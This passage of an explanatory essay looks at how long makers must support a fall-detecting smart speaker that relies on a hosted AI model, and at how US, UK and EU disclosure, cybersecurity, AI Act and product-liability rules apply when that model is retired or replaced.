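Home Assistant already draws a similar line. According to Zhou, its official updates describe a design that keeps generative models out of critical tasks.

The speaker can't separate these functions completely. Its siren can work for decades without an update, but a siren is of little use to someone who lives alone with no neighbours nearby. Calling for help requires a network, and the software and hardware that connect to it will eventually need to change.

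## Who must keep the device supported, and what buyers are told

Even a speaker with a siren, a local fallback and an open-weight model needs someone to maintain it for as long as people use it. Before buying one, a customer might want to know how long the maker will support it and whether any law requires that support.

### What buyers can find out

In September and October 2024, FTC staff checked the product pages of 184 connected devices to see how long the software would be supported. Only 21 pages gave a duration or an end date. Staff allowed three minutes for each page and another three for searching Google, where they found an answer for 43 of the other devices. They found no answer for the remaining 120, or 65%.

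Some of the answers weren't much help. One offered support "as long as your device is fully operational", which is circular if the device stops operating when support ends. Two pages promised "lifetime" support, but elsewhere on the same makers' websites the staff found that support for one device would end in 2028 and that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. Google's AI-written summary listed three to six months of updates for a third device, but that figure was its battery life.

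The staff didn't open manuals, warranties or terms of use, so we can't tell from the study how many makers had a support policy. It does show what a shopper could learn in six minutes, which is probably longer than most would spend.

According to Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*, only three of 21 brands told buyers how long they would support their large appliances, and none promised more than five years. Consumers expect these appliances to last ten years.

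Haney and Furman surveyed 412 American smart-home users in April 2021 for *Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices*. Depending on the kind of device, between 77% and 90% thought updates were important, but fewer than half worried that the manufacturer would eventually stop supporting it. 40% said they would replace a sensor, such as a smoke or leak detector, as soon as possible if support ended. For every kind of device, at least one person in ten said they would do nothing.

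In the survey, 45% of respondents wanted to hear about the end of support by email, 31% through a message in the app and 19% by letter. All respondents managed their own devices, but someone who needs a fall alarm may not, and a letter may well be the best choice for that person.

An end date on the box would help, but people misread such dates. Haney and Furman cite an Australian government survey of 6,000 people in which a third thought an expiry date came with an extended warranty, and another 20% thought the device would stop working on that date. A smart bulb would usually keep working, but a speaker that relies on a hosted model might not. A useful label for the speaker would therefore give separate end dates for security updates and fall recognition, and disclose that another company runs the model.

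### Disclosure rules in the United States and Britain

FTC staff suggested that existing American consumer law may already require some disclosure. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act requires companies that give a written warranty on a product costing more than $15 to make the warranty available before the sale and to describe clearly what it covers. Leaving out how long updates will last may violate the Act. It may also be deceptive for a maker to imply how long a product will work without disclosing how long it will provide the updates the product needs.

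The deception theory fits the speaker well, because a maker that advertised "ten years of protection" while knowing that its model provider promised only one year would have left out something that matters to buyers. But the staff paper is an opinion about what the law may cover, not a rule or a court decision.

Consumer Reports wants makers to print a guaranteed minimum support time on the packaging. It would cover both security updates and the cloud resources that keep the product working. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for connected devices, requires far less. Consumer Reports pointed out in 2024 that a company could get the label while stating that it had no plans to give a support date.

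In 2025, Consumer Reports and allied groups drafted a model law, the Connected Consumer Products End of Life Disclosure Act, that would require makers to disclose when support ends. Such a law would let buyers compare products, but a maker could comply by printing a very early date.

Since April 29, 2024, Britain's product security regime has required makers of connected consumer products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but it lets them choose the length. A maker of speakers that detect falls could provide every security update it promised even if the speakers stopped detecting falls.

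### The European support period

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers of products that connect to another device or a network to deal with security vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Makers must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Where technically feasible, the product must also notify its users when that date arrives.

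*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a commentary by the security company SCHUTZWERK, emphasises that products people will use for more than five years need longer support. A speaker that people will use for ten years should therefore get about ten years of support. However, makers may consider the support periods of core components they buy from other companies. A maker might cite its hosted model's 18-month life as a reason to offer less than ten years, though it couldn't go below five.

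A maker that is about to close and so can't meet its obligations must warn the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. The rule doesn't require anyone to keep the servers running. It would have added little for owners of Moxie or the AI Pin, since both companies warned their customers.

Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. According to SCHUTZWERK, only the reporting duties apply to products placed on the market before December 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date. So a speaker sold this Christmas could remain in use until 2036 without its maker ever being required to support it for five years.

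### Whose software is the model?

The Act treats a product's "remote data processing" as part of the product. Processing counts if it meets three conditions:

1. It takes place at a distance from the product.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
3. The maker designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the maker's responsibility.

Companies were unsure how this applied to cloud services, and in July 2025 the industry body DIGITALEUROPE called for urgent clarification in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025). The European Commission published draft guidance in March 2026 and a final version on July 27. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final version applies the same three conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably follow it, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *EU Cyber Resilience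 Act* (2026).

The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* applies the second condition to every function, not just the main one, even if there is a manual alternative. Switching a smart bulb on remotely, for example, still counts as a function if the owner can also do it by hand. For this law at least, that answers Consumer Reports' worry about the thermostat that "still functions" because someone can turn it up by hand.

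The speaker's model meets the first two conditions but fails the third. In the draft guidance, "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" refers to software that another company builds solely for the maker, to the maker's specifications, and that the maker owns. Licensing an existing service, even a slightly modified one, doesn't count. The draft gives the example of an e-reader whose maker stores customers' books with a general storage company. Customers can't open their books without the storage service, but it isn't part of the product, because the storage company offers it to anyone for any purpose. OpenAI and Google sell their models in the same way.

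| Part of the speaker's system | Does the speaker need it for a function? | Did the maker develop it? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's server, with its instruction and final rule | Yes | Yes | Part of the product |
| Hosted model | Yes | No | Similar to a component from another company |
| Hosted model that the maker has fine-tuned | Yes | Probably not, if it is only a slightly modified version | Probably the same |
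| Mobile or home internet connection | The draft treats it only as a communication channel | No | Neither |

The hosted model's status still requires the device maker to assess the risks of relying on the model, check the provider's security and build protections into the speaker itself. In an example about a bank that sends notifications through another company's platform, the draft lists resilience against outages among the possible protections. This comes close to recommending a local fallback. But these duties concern cybersecurity, and none of them obliges the model provider to keep a model available.

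The third condition may also treat identical devices differently depending on whether the seller developed the model. If Google sold a fall-alert speaker that used Gemini, the model would presumably be part of the product, because Google would have developed both. If a small company sold an identical speaker and paid Google for the same model, the model would not be part of the product. Owners of either speaker would lose fall recognition if Google retired the model without a replacement.

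Under the draft, a maker doesn't even have to check on the operator of a mobile network its product uses. So a speaker with its own mobile connection could lose the ability to call for help, as Toyota's cars did, without its maker breaking this rule.

### Missed falls and security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If an attacker could play a sound that stopped the model from detecting a fall, the speaker's maker would have to deal with the problem throughout the support period. If a replacement model missed the same fall because the television was on, that would not be a vulnerability, even though the consequences for the person who fell would be the same. A duty to provide security updates therefore doesn't generally cover a loss of tested behaviour.

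A model's retirement is harder to classify. The Act counts an incident as severe if it harms a product's ability to protect the availability of important functions. Recognising falls is an important function, and it may be unavailable after a retirement.

If this argument succeeded, the maker would have to report the failure and tell the affected owners, which would be better than silence. But it seems unlikely to succeed, because the *CRA draft guidance* describes these incidents as ones in which something has compromised the product's security. A retirement that the provider announced months earlier hardly fits that description.

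### Does a new model make a new product?

Before selling a product, a maker usually has to show that it meets legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. If the maker later makes a "substantial modification", European law treats the result as a new product that needs a new assessment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose.

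A new model that still recognises falls would usually do neither, even if it recognised fewer of them. The draft guidance adds that a major change to another company's cloud service should not count as a substantial modification, because the maker isn't responsible for that service. It encourages makers to ask their suppliers to tell them about changes, since makers may then need to revise their risk assessment. A device maker would have had nothing more to do under this rule when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a different model.

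This leniency may be justified, because a speaker might go through nine forced changes in ten years, and if each required a new assessment, its maker might put off moving to a better model. Even after a major change, makers needn't repeat tests on unaffected parts, and they must reassess the support period but not necessarily extend it, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance. Technology companies had asked for some of this flexibility. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes that make routine security fixes less likely to create a heavy compliance burden.

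#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is better suited to the problem, because its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems include accuracy and robustness as well as cybersecurity. A modification is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's purpose. A replacement model that missed more falls could count as a substantial modification.

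But the speaker probably isn't high-risk. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), high-risk AI in products must be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body.

An AI system that recognizes falls looks like a safety component, which is one of two conditions for counting as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety. The second condition, that the product needs an outside assessment, is harder to meet. Under the amendments, an assessment needed only because of radio interference, for example, doesn't count if the interference poses no risk to health or safety. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification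 of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) conclude that many consumer systems, such as smart home appliances, won't be high-risk. A fall detector sold as a medical device would be more likely to meet both conditions.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products to August 2, 2028. A maker that has sold at least one unit of a product type by then can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Whether a new hosted model counts as such a change is debatable. If it does, a model's retirement could bring an old design under the AI Act for the first time.

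Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's test, the AI Act covers the model supplier. It calls the company responsible for the complete AI system the "provider", which here would normally be the device maker. The device maker and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the device maker needs to comply with the law. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule.

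A maker of a high-risk fall detector could use the agreement to ask for warning of changes and access to a new model before switching to it. But the rule is about help with legal compliance and doesn't require the supplier to keep selling the model.

#### Planning changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes which changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and how it will assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a maker planned in its original assessment.

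For a fall detector, such a plan might require any new model to recognise at least 98% of falls in a set of unused recordings before any device switches to it. This suits a hosted model better than a new application for every retirement, because the maker knows that models will be retired but not which model will be next. The plan wouldn't work if models were replaced automatically, because the new model would be in people's homes before the maker had tested it.

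### Compensation after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to protecting tested behaviour, but only after someone has been hurt. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

The directive treats software as a product. A digital service can count as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. This can include another company's service if the manufacturer agreed to its integration. A hosted model that the speaker's maker chose would therefore probably count, and the maker couldn't avoid liability just because the model became defective after the sale. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, so an injured person might have a claim against the model provider too.

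A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection may itself be defective, even though internet access isn't a component in this sense. This gives makers another reason to include a local fallback.

Winning a claim could still be difficult. The speaker didn't cause the fall, so the family could claim only for the harm caused by the hours the person spent on the floor without help. They would normally need to show that the speaker was defective and that the defect caused this harm, although courts can presume these things in some technically complex cases. To show that a replacement model was worse, they might need recordings and test results that only the companies have. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, so its effect on support depends on how much makers fear being sued.

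| Law | Application | Does it reach a hosted model? | Does it cover a loss of fall recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American warranty and deception law | Already applies | Indirectly, through what the maker tells buyers | Possibly, if the maker misled buyers |
| British product security regime | Since April 2024 | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | As something like a component, for which the maker must manage security risks | Generally only if an attacker could exploit the fault |
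| AI Act, for AI in products | High-risk rules from August 2028 | Yes, through a written agreement | Yes, but the speaker probably isn't high-risk |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Probably | Yes, after an injury |

### What a maker can reasonably promise

None of these laws clearly requires the maker to keep the speaker's fall detection working for ten years, though there is a good argument that one should. The maker decided to rely on a hosted model and advertised what the speaker could do with it. The owner has no contract with the model provider and no way to choose another model. The maker can compare suppliers, pay for a backup and include these costs in the price, so it can manage the risk of the model being withdrawn much better than the owner can.

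One objection to a strict duty of support is that a device maker can't promise long-term access to a model if its supplier doesn't sell it. No major provider ordinarily offers a model for ten years, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o customers only half the notice its policy called for. A strict duty could also favour companies such as Google that own their models, and keep smaller makers' useful products off the market.

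Even without retirements, ten years of service is expensive to promise. Senecta's prototype would cost roughly $400 a year to run, so a maker that charged for everything up front would need to add about $4,000 to the price of each speaker. The running cost may fall a long way over that time, but a maker can't count on it. A monthly subscription is easier to sell, though it gives the maker a reason to stop the service once too few customers remain. A promise also may not survive bankruptcy. After Futurehome's bankruptcy, the new operator introduced a subscription.

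The objection about suppliers is convincing against a promise to keep a particular model, but much weaker against a promise to keep a function. Carmakers give warranties on cars that contain other companies' parts, and if a supplier stops making a part, they find another supplier. Similarly, the speaker's maker could promise that until a stated date the speaker will recognise at least a certain share of falls in a published test. If it failed to do this, it would have to tell owners and refund part of the price. The help button and local fallback would have to work throughout that period. The maker could then change models as often as it needed to, and would bear the risk of choosing an unreliable supplier.

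A good average can hide new failures, so the promise would also need separate minimums for the most important kinds of fall, such as slides off the bed. That would make testing more expensive.

The maker also can't give owners more warning than the model provider gives it. A law could require providers to give longer notice and let customers refuse automatic replacement of a model. The law could reasonably cover only customers who declare that they use the model for safety, because most chatbots and writing tools don't need this protection.

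Providers might respond by banning safety uses in their terms. The AI Act already allows something similar. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company normally has to help with compliance, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed in this way. If the main providers banned fall detection, makers would have to use open-weight models or models that run on the speaker itself. These might be less accurate, but no provider could withdraw them.
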